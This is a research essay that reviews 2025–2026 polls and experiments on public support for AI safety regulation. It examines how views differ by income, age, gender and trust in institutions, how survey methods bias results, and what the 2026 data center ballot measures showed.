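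The gender gap is large, and it is more certain than the income gap because men and women each make up about half of any sample. Women were 16 points less likely than men to expect AI to do more good than harm, both in daily life and in health care. Gottfried and colleagues found that 33% of women expected AI to affect them negatively and 17% positively, while men split about evenly. 68% of women and 58% of men said that AI was advancing too quickly. Lack of experience explains less of the gender gap than it might of the income gap, since 47% of women and 50% of men used chatbots, although more men used them daily. Men and women differed by only 3 points on whether the government was doing enough.

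In the Pew survey, 41% of Asian adults expected AI to affect them positively, roughly twice the share of White, Hispanic or Black adults. Gottfried and colleagues report that Asian adults still differed from the other groups after controlling for gender, age, income and education. The survey included only Asian adults who speak English. Majorities of all four groups said that AI was advancing too quickly.

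Smaller polls can easily mislead because they include few people from some groups. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors stricter rules on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 62% of White voters but only 37% of Hispanic voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. The Hispanic figure comes from 55 people. AIPI's overall margin of error is 4.2 points, which scales up to about 18 points for a group that small, so the true figure could be roughly 20% to 55%. Hispanic voters made up 5% of the sample and 11% of the weighted results, so each of the 55 counted about double.

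### Do the old and the poor want AI sooner?

Few Americans want AI to advance faster, although the old and the poor would if their wishes followed Bostrom's account of their interests. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. In the Pew survey, only 2% said too slowly.

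These totals are so low that no group as large as a fifth of adults could have a majority wanting faster progress. Even if everyone in Pew's 2% belonged to the poorest fifth, they would make up only 10% of it. With AP-NORC's 8%, the share would be 40%.

Older people do have the medical hopes that Bostrom's argument relies on. In the February and March wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next 10 years, compared with 43% of adults under 30. But those hopes have not made older people want AI to move faster. YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over and 64% of those under 30 thought AI was moving too fast. In the Pew survey, between 61% and 65% of every age group thought so.

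Poorer people tend to have worse health and so more to gain from better treatment, yet 54% of respondents in the lowest income band of Quinnipiac's poll expected AI to do more harm than good in health care. Quinnipiac did not ask why, but these respondents may doubt that the treatments would reach them, or they may be thinking of insurers using AI to reject claims.

The polls are an imperfect test of Bostrom's claim. Pollsters asked about the present pace of AI, and someone who finds it too fast could still want superintelligence within 10 years. Bostrom's claim was also about people's interests, not their stated preferences. Even so, a politician's promise of faster AI would attract few old or poor voters.

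### Why polls disagree about age

AIPI found the largest age gap. When it asked whether people were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about the risks, the share of voters who said they were somewhat or mostly concerned was 41% among those aged 18 to 34, 50% among those aged 35 to 49, 53% among those aged 50 to 64, and 73% among those 65 and over. Quinnipiac found almost no such rise. Between 78% and 82% of every generation from Gen Z (born from 1997 on) to the baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned, as were 72% of the oldest group, born before 1946.

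The difference may come from how pollsters find their respondents. AIPI used opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for small rewards. YouGov, which conducted the CBS News (2026) poll of 2,058 adults in May, also relies on volunteers. Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Pew choose people at random. The table compares their results for the youngest and oldest adults, including those from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June.

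| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Answer | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June | Volunteers | More concerned than excited | 41% | 73% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Random | More concerned than excited | 55% | 59% |
| CBS News, May | Volunteers | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 57% | 66% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Random | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 73% | 63% |
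| Quinnipiac University, March | Random | AI will reduce job opportunities | 81% | 57% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Random | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 47% | 30% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Random | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% |

Young people appear less worried about AI than older people in surveys of volunteers, but about as worried, or more so, in random samples. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that AP-NORC, which also samples at random, found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Concern among the young has also risen quickly. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, compared with 43% of those 65 and over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds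 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in one year.

Opt-in panels attract bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward and often claim to be young or Hispanic. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults with four trap questions. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social media platform that did not exist, and 18% fell for at least one trap. AIPI adjusted its results according to whether people passed attention checks, but Mercer notes that many such checks miss most bogus respondents.

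Random clicking cannot explain much of AIPI's age gap, however. When another AIPI question offered a choice between no regulation, mandatory safety measures and "not sure", only 8% of voters under 35 chose no regulation. If people who click at random split evenly among the three answers, they make up at most about 24% of that age group. Removing them would raise the group's concern from 41% to only about 43%. It seems more likely that young people who join web panels are keener on technology than those who don't, or that young likely voters differ from other young adults.

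Sampling doesn't fully explain the differences between polls either. An earlier Fox News poll of registered voters found that those 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. Still, the random samples agree well enough to rule out a general pattern of older Americans worrying more about AI.

### What people mean by regulation

People can want more regulation without supporting a particular safety measure. Quinnipiac asked about regulating "the use of AI", which could make respondents think of fake videos, job applications or children's chatbots. In the same poll, 45% of adults wanted the federal government to require disclosure of AI-generated material in political ads, and another 38% wanted it banned from these ads. Someone thinking of such ads could say the government was doing too little and have no opinion about a 60-day wait between frontier models.

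Support for a measure also depends on the alternatives offered. AIPI asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, to last until research proved such systems safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security measures, support for the ban fell to 21%, and 66% chose the safety measures. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favors their side.

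The choice of question can also create or hide a difference between groups. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, both among those with a college degree and among those without. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 25% of voters without a degree chose the ban, compared with 13% of those with one. AIPI also gave voters an argument for and an argument against a bill to require safety tests before release, then asked whether they supported it. Among voters with a degree, 80% supported the bill, compared with 66% of those without, who were more often unsure. Women in this survey were more concerned about AI than men (65% to 47%) but slightly less likely to support the bill.

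## Does support for safety measures survive when a cost is named?

A poll question that names a policy's downside as well as its benefit is harder to answer than one that asks only whether the government should do more about AI. In 2025 Gallup asked American adults such a trade-off question with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with the country's technological lead. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Large majorities of both parties favored keeping the rules, although 79% of all adults also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

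The Gallup result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so for them slower development is a benefit of the rules. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so someone thinking only of data privacy could have given the majority answer.

### Who pays in the trade-off questions?

Other pollsters have named downsides that fewer people would welcome. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to take their time and build AI properly, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. Of these questions, this is the closest to Bostrom's worry about delay, but the pollsters didn't specify the breakthroughs, and a patient waiting for a cancer drug might have answered differently if they had mentioned one.

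In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules on AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority did, but gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, though more of them wanted it than not. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that offered a similar choice, about 8 in 10 voters favored careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

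The most one-sided result comes from AIPI's June 2026 survey, in which likely voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says this question and the two about a temporary ban on more powerful AI "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". However, the exact wording in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that voters read a short description of each approach, with no argument against the standards and no mention of their cost. The question did mention guardrails against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control.

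AIPI included objections in other questions, and support was lower on those. The table shows four of these questions, along with the earlier polls that gave percentages.

| Poll | Safety option | Cost or objection mentioned | Chose safety | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and security rules | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop AI slowly | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
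| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Losing ground to countries like China (implied) | about 80% | about 20% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Cybersecurity requirements for developers | Compliance costs and slower development | 70% | 14% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation and government control | 65% | 19% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Government tests for national security risks | Government influence over companies and slower development | 59% | 23% |
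| AIPI, June 2026 | Safety standards shared with other countries | Foreign influence and slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |

Support was lowest when the opponents' argument mentioned China, with 49% of Republicans in favor. But some people dislike international agreements for reasons unrelated to China. AIPI did not ask about any of these policies both with and without the objection, so its survey can't show how much each objection reduced support.

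The costs in the table are mostly abstract. They fall on the country as a whole or on AI companies, and a respondent could accept them all without expecting to lose a job, pay a higher bill or wait longer for treatment. The polls therefore show that most Americans would accept costs to AI companies and to the national lead, but not what costs they would accept for themselves.

### Agreement bias and weakly held opinions

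AIPI's highest figures came from asking voters whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Questions in this format are prone to agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Another AIPI statement, which 84% agreed with, combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Someone who doubts the first claim but sees no harm in the second will probably still agree.

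Pollsters can measure agreement bias by giving half of their sample the opposite statement. Suppose that 86% of one half agree that there should be an off switch, and 30% of the other half (an invented figure) agree that there is no need for one. Support in the second half is then at most 70%, so a fair estimate would be about 78%, midway between the two. Forced choices avoid the problem because people can't agree with both options, so agreement bias doesn't explain the results of Gallup's trade-off question or AIPI's choice between standards and no regulation.

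Support in a forced choice depends on the alternative, as AIPI's questions about a ban showed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 favored a pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. The Future of Life Institute found 64% support for an immediate pause. Only 21% of AIPI's voters preferred a ban to mandatory standards. AIPI named no cost for the ban, so this result doesn't show that the rest found it too expensive. They may have thought that standards would be enough.

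Many people also have no settled opinion about AI policy and form one while answering survey questions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) provides some evidence from an experiment that gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI. If messages about the environment can do that, a well-funded campaign about higher prices or lost cures might do more.

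Support may also be lower when the question names AI's benefits. In January 2024 Verasight told respondents that some people want faster development because AI will improve lives and make economies richer, while others want slower development because of the safety risks. In Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, 47% sided with slowing down, 24% with speeding up, and 29% with neither. The 47% is well below the 67% who favored a pause 18 months later, although the questions differ and concern about AI has grown since 2024.

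Still, hearing an objection doesn't usually eliminate majority support. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that survey respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties favored all five of the survey's proposals for domestic regulation.

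### An experiment in seven countries

The most careful test of whether people put safety ahead of innovation is a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a policy to measure how much each affects people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation in AI. Governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

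Because the features were assigned at random, safety proposals differed systematically from innovation proposals only in their purpose. People chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often when its purpose was safety, or about 56% compared with 44%. This gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time. The other two features, government authority and international rules, each added only about 3 points.

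A 61% majority is clear but much smaller than the majority in Gallup's poll. This is probably partly because Gallup's respondents chose between keeping rules and reducing them, whereas both proposals in the experiment were forms of regulation, and innovation is an attractive goal. Careless answers also pull any result toward an even split. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. People also tended to choose whichever proposal came first, which won 55.8% of the time, not far below the 61% for safety. Many of these choices therefore can't have been firmly held.

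The preference for safety varied widely between countries. It was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. The differences in India and China were not statistically significant in the main analysis, though both were when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights. The preference was stronger among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable and, as self-interest would predict, among those who expected AI to negatively affect them personally.

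Choosing safety in the experiment often meant giving up a proposal for innovation, as in a trade-off question, but respondents did not learn how much innovation they would lose or whether the loss would affect them. Lundgren and Tallberg also described harms closer to everyday politics than human extinction, including job losses, biased policing, and weapons that operate with little human oversight. Someone who wants protection from losing a job to AI may not want to delay training the next frontier model.

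### Do richer people want more safety or less?

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and no country averaged below the midpoint of 4. Support rose with income and education, even after adjusting for age, country, perceived risk and several other differences. People with a middle level of education scored about half a point higher than those with the least. Agreement bias probably doesn't explain this pattern, since survey researchers usually find it is stronger among people with less education.

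In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, however, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among "elite" respondents than among non-elites, though both groups preferred safety. The 1,632 elites had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, while the 6,446 non-elites had none of the three.

The two results are compatible, because a person can want regulation without wanting its main purpose to be safety. A manager might want clear rules so that the company can adopt AI without fear of lawsuits. A cleaner with no strong view on regulation might still choose safety over innovation that other people will profit from. If so, poorer people's lower support for regulation doesn't reflect a wish for faster AI. That is consistent with the American polls, in which poorer people were much less likely to expect AI to do them good, but not with the idea that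 people with less to lose want to gamble on AI.

But the gap between elites and others is less certain than the overall preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the comparison, which leaves out everyone between the two extremes and combines seven countries with very different mixes of people. Nearly half of the high-income respondents lived in China or India, where the preference for safety was weakest. Elites also favored government over company authority more strongly than others did, by 8.6 points, and that preference was strongest in China. Differences between countries may therefore explain some of the apparent gap between classes.

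### What would people pay?

Searches up to December 2026 found no survey of support for an AI safety measure described as lowering wages, raising taxes or household bills, or delaying medical treatment, and so no comparison of such support by income. This is a large gap, because these effects are the most likely to divide rich from poor.

Economists have calculated willingness to pay for safety from a model rather than by asking people. Growiec and Prettner calculated what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. When γ is 1, the share is at least 70%. But the planner would be giving up consumption in a world that AI has made very rich. If consumption grows by 30% a year, losing 70% of it sets people back less than five years. A household paying for safety out of this month's wages is in a very different position.

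*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on handing everyday tasks to AI agents, found that the median monthly price people would pay was $8.99 for help at work, $5 for help with medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something. These sums suggest that many people would not miss such services much if a safety measure delayed them, but they are weak evidence of how much people would value a cure for a fatal disease.

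A better study would assign each respondent a cost at random. One group might read that mandatory testing would add $50 a year to their household's bills, another $200 and another $1,000, with the same reduction in risk each time. The researchers could then see how quickly support falls in each income group, since $200 is 0.8% of a $25,000 income but only 0.1% of a $200,000 income. Surveys on carbon taxes have shown support falling when the cost to households rises.

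The study would also need a version in which the policy causes a delay, such as a four-month wait for new treatments, because a charge and a delay could divide rich and poor in opposite ways. Poorer people have less money to spare, so a charge should put off more of them. But they also expect less from AI, so a delay might put off more of the rich. A poll that mentions only "slower development" tells people about the delay, which poorer people mind least, but leaves out the charge, which they probably mind most.

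### What would move people to act?

A majority can favor a safety measure and still do nothing to get it adopted. When few voters care about an issue, interest groups and officials have more influence over the outcome, and an industry facing a large cost has a strong incentive to use that influence.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them four at a time to 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person picked the most and least compelling of the four, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk, meaning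 human extinction, came last.

The method ranks messages against one another, so the last-placed theme might still persuade many people. It also records what people think would persuade them, not what they go on to do. Three messages are a small sample of the possible messages about extinction, and a single message can affect a theme's average, as an unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a strategy to promote, since they want to build public pressure for rules on AI.

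Even so, the ranking is consistent with the rest of the evidence. People will agree that losing control of AI is a serious risk when a pollster raises it, but they worry more about other things. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, which suggests that people dismiss only the less familiar kind of catastrophe. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a reason for political action.

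AI as a whole has also ranked low among political issues. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues drew on, it ranked behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In an online survey of 8,559 Americans in January (Blue Rose Research, 2026), it ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's in the past year.

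### Data centers and the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 elections, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to Arria's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control.

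For many of these voters, limiting data centers was a way to avoid a cost. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a Texas campaign to end data centers' sales tax exemption, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools and "giving billions to data centers". Towns that reject a project give up construction jobs and tax revenue, so these votes are some evidence that people will accept a local loss. But they accepted it mainly to avoid other losses to their town, rather than to make AI safer.

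However, objections to data centers are partly about AI itself. When AIPI asked voters to choose between a local data center with no AI-specific rules and no data center, 57% chose no data center and 21% chose the data center. When the data center came with rules on safety, security and transparency, and with job protections such as retraining, the share choosing no data center fell to 38%, and 47% accepted the data center. The rules did not mention electricity, water or noise. AIPI combined the safety rules with the job protections, so the effect of each is unknown.

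The restrictions could slow AI development, whatever the voters' reasons for supporting them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. People who never think about catastrophic risk can vote for such a measure if it also protects their taxes or their neighborhood. But it may not reduce the risk much, since companies can build elsewhere and limiting data centers doesn't test the models that run in them.

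Observers disagree about how much AI affected the national result. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines two issues, and a voter can call an issue major without changing sides because of it. Hashim concluded that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

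Campaign spending doesn't settle the question. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, notes that well-funded groups in favor of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But by Gage's figures, these groups spent $27.9 million, less than the $44.4 million spent by groups that favor AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters backed guardrails on AI. The data center measures are weak evidence for this, because none of them put safety tests, licenses or a wait between models to a vote. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) make the more modest claim that AI mattered mainly through issues that decided votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government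 serves the wealthy.

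## Do people who distrust institutions reject AI safety rules?

Whether people who distrust institutions reject AI safety rules depends largely on which institutions they distrust. Distrust of AI companies is a reason to want someone else to control them, while people who distrust government have reason to expect a safety measure to do less good than officials promise. Someone who thinks the government serves the wealthy may want strict rules for AI companies, or may doubt that officials would enforce them. Someone who distrusts the entire political system might want to stop AI because they think nobody deserves to be in charge of it, or might not mind if AI brings the system down.

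### Distrust of companies and of government

Few Americans think the people developing AI represent their interests. In its March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI development is "being led by people or organizations that represent your interests". The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

| Group | Represent my interests | Do not represent my interests | Don't know enough to say |
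|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5 | 47 | 46 |
| Income under $50,000 | 5 | 45 | 48 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 6 | 53 | 39 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 3 | 52 | 43 |
| Over $200,000 | 8 | 48 | 42 |
| Know a great deal about AI | 9 | 64 | 27 |
| Know hardly anything about AI | 1 | 29 | 69 |

Income makes a large difference to people's hopes for AI but little difference to whether they think AI's leaders represent them. Even in the richest and most hopeful band, only 8% think so, so people can expect to gain from an industry without believing that it works for them. Knowledge of AI matters more. People who know little about AI are mostly unsure who its leaders represent, while most of those who know a great deal say the leaders do not represent them.

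Confidence in the government is no higher. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The totals were similar in 2024, at 62% and 59%, but Democrats have since replaced Republicans as the party more skeptical of the government. The share with little or no confidence in it rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so the answers probably depend a good deal on who is in power.

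People who have little confidence in the government may still want it to regulate AI. A month after the Pew survey, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Many Democrats may have low confidence because they think officials regulate too little. Although voters doubt both the government and companies, 62% told AIPI that the government should lead on safety standards, while 24% chose companies. Only 16% would bar the states from regulating AI, so people who have lost confidence in the federal government may still accept rules from their own state.

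In some countries, distrust of government may affect who people want to write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms to those developed by governments, and that Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. They point to earlier research in which people favored private alternatives where the state was poorly equipped to govern complex technologies.

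### How trust relates to support

In the United States, trust in companies and trust in government seem to be related in opposite ways to support for restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.8 for slowing down AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and 4.7 for banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

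The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. All results adjust for age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Slowdown | Bans | Slowdown, also adjusting for perceived risk | Bans, also adjusting for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
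| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | not included | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor. It covers harm to oneself, other Americans and future generations, as well as human extinction. Income predicts almost nothing, with coefficients of 0.03 for a slowdown and 0.07 for bans in the model that includes only background characteristics.

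The figures for trust in government need careful reading because two of the three questions behind them concern whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People who think regulation is impossible have little reason to support it. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust itself, both coefficients fell to 0.09.

Without any adjustment, people who trusted the government more were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28) or bans (−0.20). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI technology more, and people with more of that trust wanted fewer restrictions. Trust in government is associated with more support only when comparing people who have the same level of trust in AI companies and the technology.

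A person who distrusts the government, the companies and AI technology should support restrictions more than average. If their trust in each is one standard deviation below average, the coefficients from the version with the single trust question imply that their support for a slowdown would be 0.5 standard deviations above average, or about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. The likely opponent is someone who distrusts the government but trusts the companies and their products. If this person is also one standard deviation from average on each measure, their support would be about 0.7 standard deviations below average.

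None of this shows that distrust causes support. All the answers come from one survey at one time, and perceived risk and support for bans may both reflect a general unease about AI. The data are also more than three years old, from a time when Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI more than Republicans did. In their newer survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulating AI, a vaguer idea than a slowdown or a ban. Neither survey mentioned a cost to the respondent. Trust in government may matter more when people have to pay, as it does with carbon taxes.

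### Do some people want the system to burn?

Research in political psychology suggests that some people who feel shut out of society would be glad to see it fall apart. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, describe a desire for "a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures". They measure it by how strongly people agree with seven statements. One is "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another is about being unable to help thinking "just let them all burn" when considering political and social institutions.

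People with a strong need for chaos might be attracted to the possibility that AI could overturn society. They might agree with everyone else that AI is dangerous and oppose safety measures for that reason. A poll that measures only how dangerous people think AI is would count them as worried.

Strong agreement with the statements is rare. Among 1,004 Americans, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, like answering 2 on a seven-point scale where 1 is the strongest disagreement. But published estimates of how many people seek chaos vary widely. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* estimates about 15% of Americans do, based on a 2021 study by Arceneaux and colleagues. Vice's *A shocking number of Americans want to just let them all burn* reports earlier results in which 24% agreed that society should burn to the ground and 40% agreed with "just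 let them all burn".

The higher figures come from single statements, and a person can be sick of Congress without enjoying destruction. PsyPost's *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* reports that the 2021 study also identified a separate group of "rebuilders", who accept disruption only if it helps to rebuild society. They might well support a safety measure, since extinction would make rebuilding impossible.

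### Lost status

Poverty alone does not seem to produce a need for chaos. Petersen and colleagues asked 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans about four kinds of worry over status. The strongest predictor was feeling that one's own deserved place in society was being taken away. A one-standard-deviation rise in that feeling went with a 5-point rise in need for chaos on a 100-point scale. Feeling personally held back added 2 points, while worries about the status of one's group added nothing. In another of their surveys, lonely people and those who placed themselves low on the social ladder scored higher, especially if they also liked taking risks to gain status.

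This matters for AI because the people who lose status may not be the people with low incomes. A well-paid professional who loses a career to AI may feel robbed of a place in society, while someone who has always been poor may not. If so, chaos-seeking could grow among people who now expect to benefit from AI.

### Can a questionnaire detect chaos-seekers?

Agreeing with any of the seven statements raises a person's score, so agreement bias can inflate it. Careless answers are a particular problem because most people score near zero. Someone who clicks at random would average about 0.5, one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a few random clickers could make up a large share of the apparent chaos-seekers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* shows that inattentive people and "survey trolls" on low-quality platforms can produce spurious results. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion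 Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests on agree-or-disagree questions, in which agreement bias could severely distort or even reverse the relationship between two attitudes.

As precautions, Petersen and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks in some of their surveys and made a revised version of the scale with two statements in favor of order, on which agreement lowers the score. The results had a similar distribution. But Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave a translation to 817 people and concluded that the two new statements measure something else. A person can be indifferent to law and order without wanting chaos. They also found that the original seven statements fall into two related groups, one about enjoying destruction and one about seeking chaos in order to rebuild.

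It is also unclear where people with a high need for chaos stand politically. Bertrams and Krispenz note that earlier research in four English-speaking countries found this need strongest on the right, but Szala's *Exploring the Need for Chaos* (2025) found no significant link with political orientation among 400 Americans.

### Would chaos-seekers gamble on AI?

A search in December 2026 found no study that measured need for chaos and attitudes to AI in the same people. The nearest evidence is about loneliness. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which lonelier people viewed AI's large-scale impact less favorably. This doesn't show whether they support safety rules, because a person can expect AI to do harm without wanting anyone to prevent it.

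An experiment on other risks suggests that chaos-seekers' willingness to gamble depends on how a choice is described. *Mindset to gain?* (Fitz, Stecula and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 2,704 and 3,002 Americans, run during budget disputes in Congress in 2023. In the first, people chose between two deals affecting 6 million jobs. One would certainly save 2 million of the jobs. The other had a one-third chance of saving them all and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Half of the participants saw the same numbers described as jobs lost. Most people preferred certainty when the deals were described as gains and the gamble when they were described as losses, which is the usual pattern in such experiments. People with a high need for chaos preferred the gamble for gains and certainty for losses.

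If the same pattern held for AI, chaos-seekers might gamble on a technology that could give them a new start, but support a safety measure presented as a way to avoid losing what they have. That is speculation, since the choices were hypothetical. Still, Fitz and colleagues conclude that destructive sentiments alone are not enough to predict people's decisions.

Anger at the system can also turn against AI companies. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people) reports that many social media users cheered the attack. Online comments can't show how common such feelings are, but these came from people hostile to AI, not from people hoping it would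 bring society down.

### A small check on the disengaged

AIPI found that 84% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, compared with 76% of people who did not vote in 2024 or voted for someone else. The last figure is a rough guide to what less engaged people think.

The lower figure might reflect disengagement, but the group is small. The results for the other two groups and the overall figure of 86% imply that it made up at most about a seventh of the weighted sample, so its margin of error is probably at least 11 points. The group also includes committed supporters of minor parties. AIPI surveyed only likely voters who had joined web panels, which leaves out most people who have disengaged from politics.

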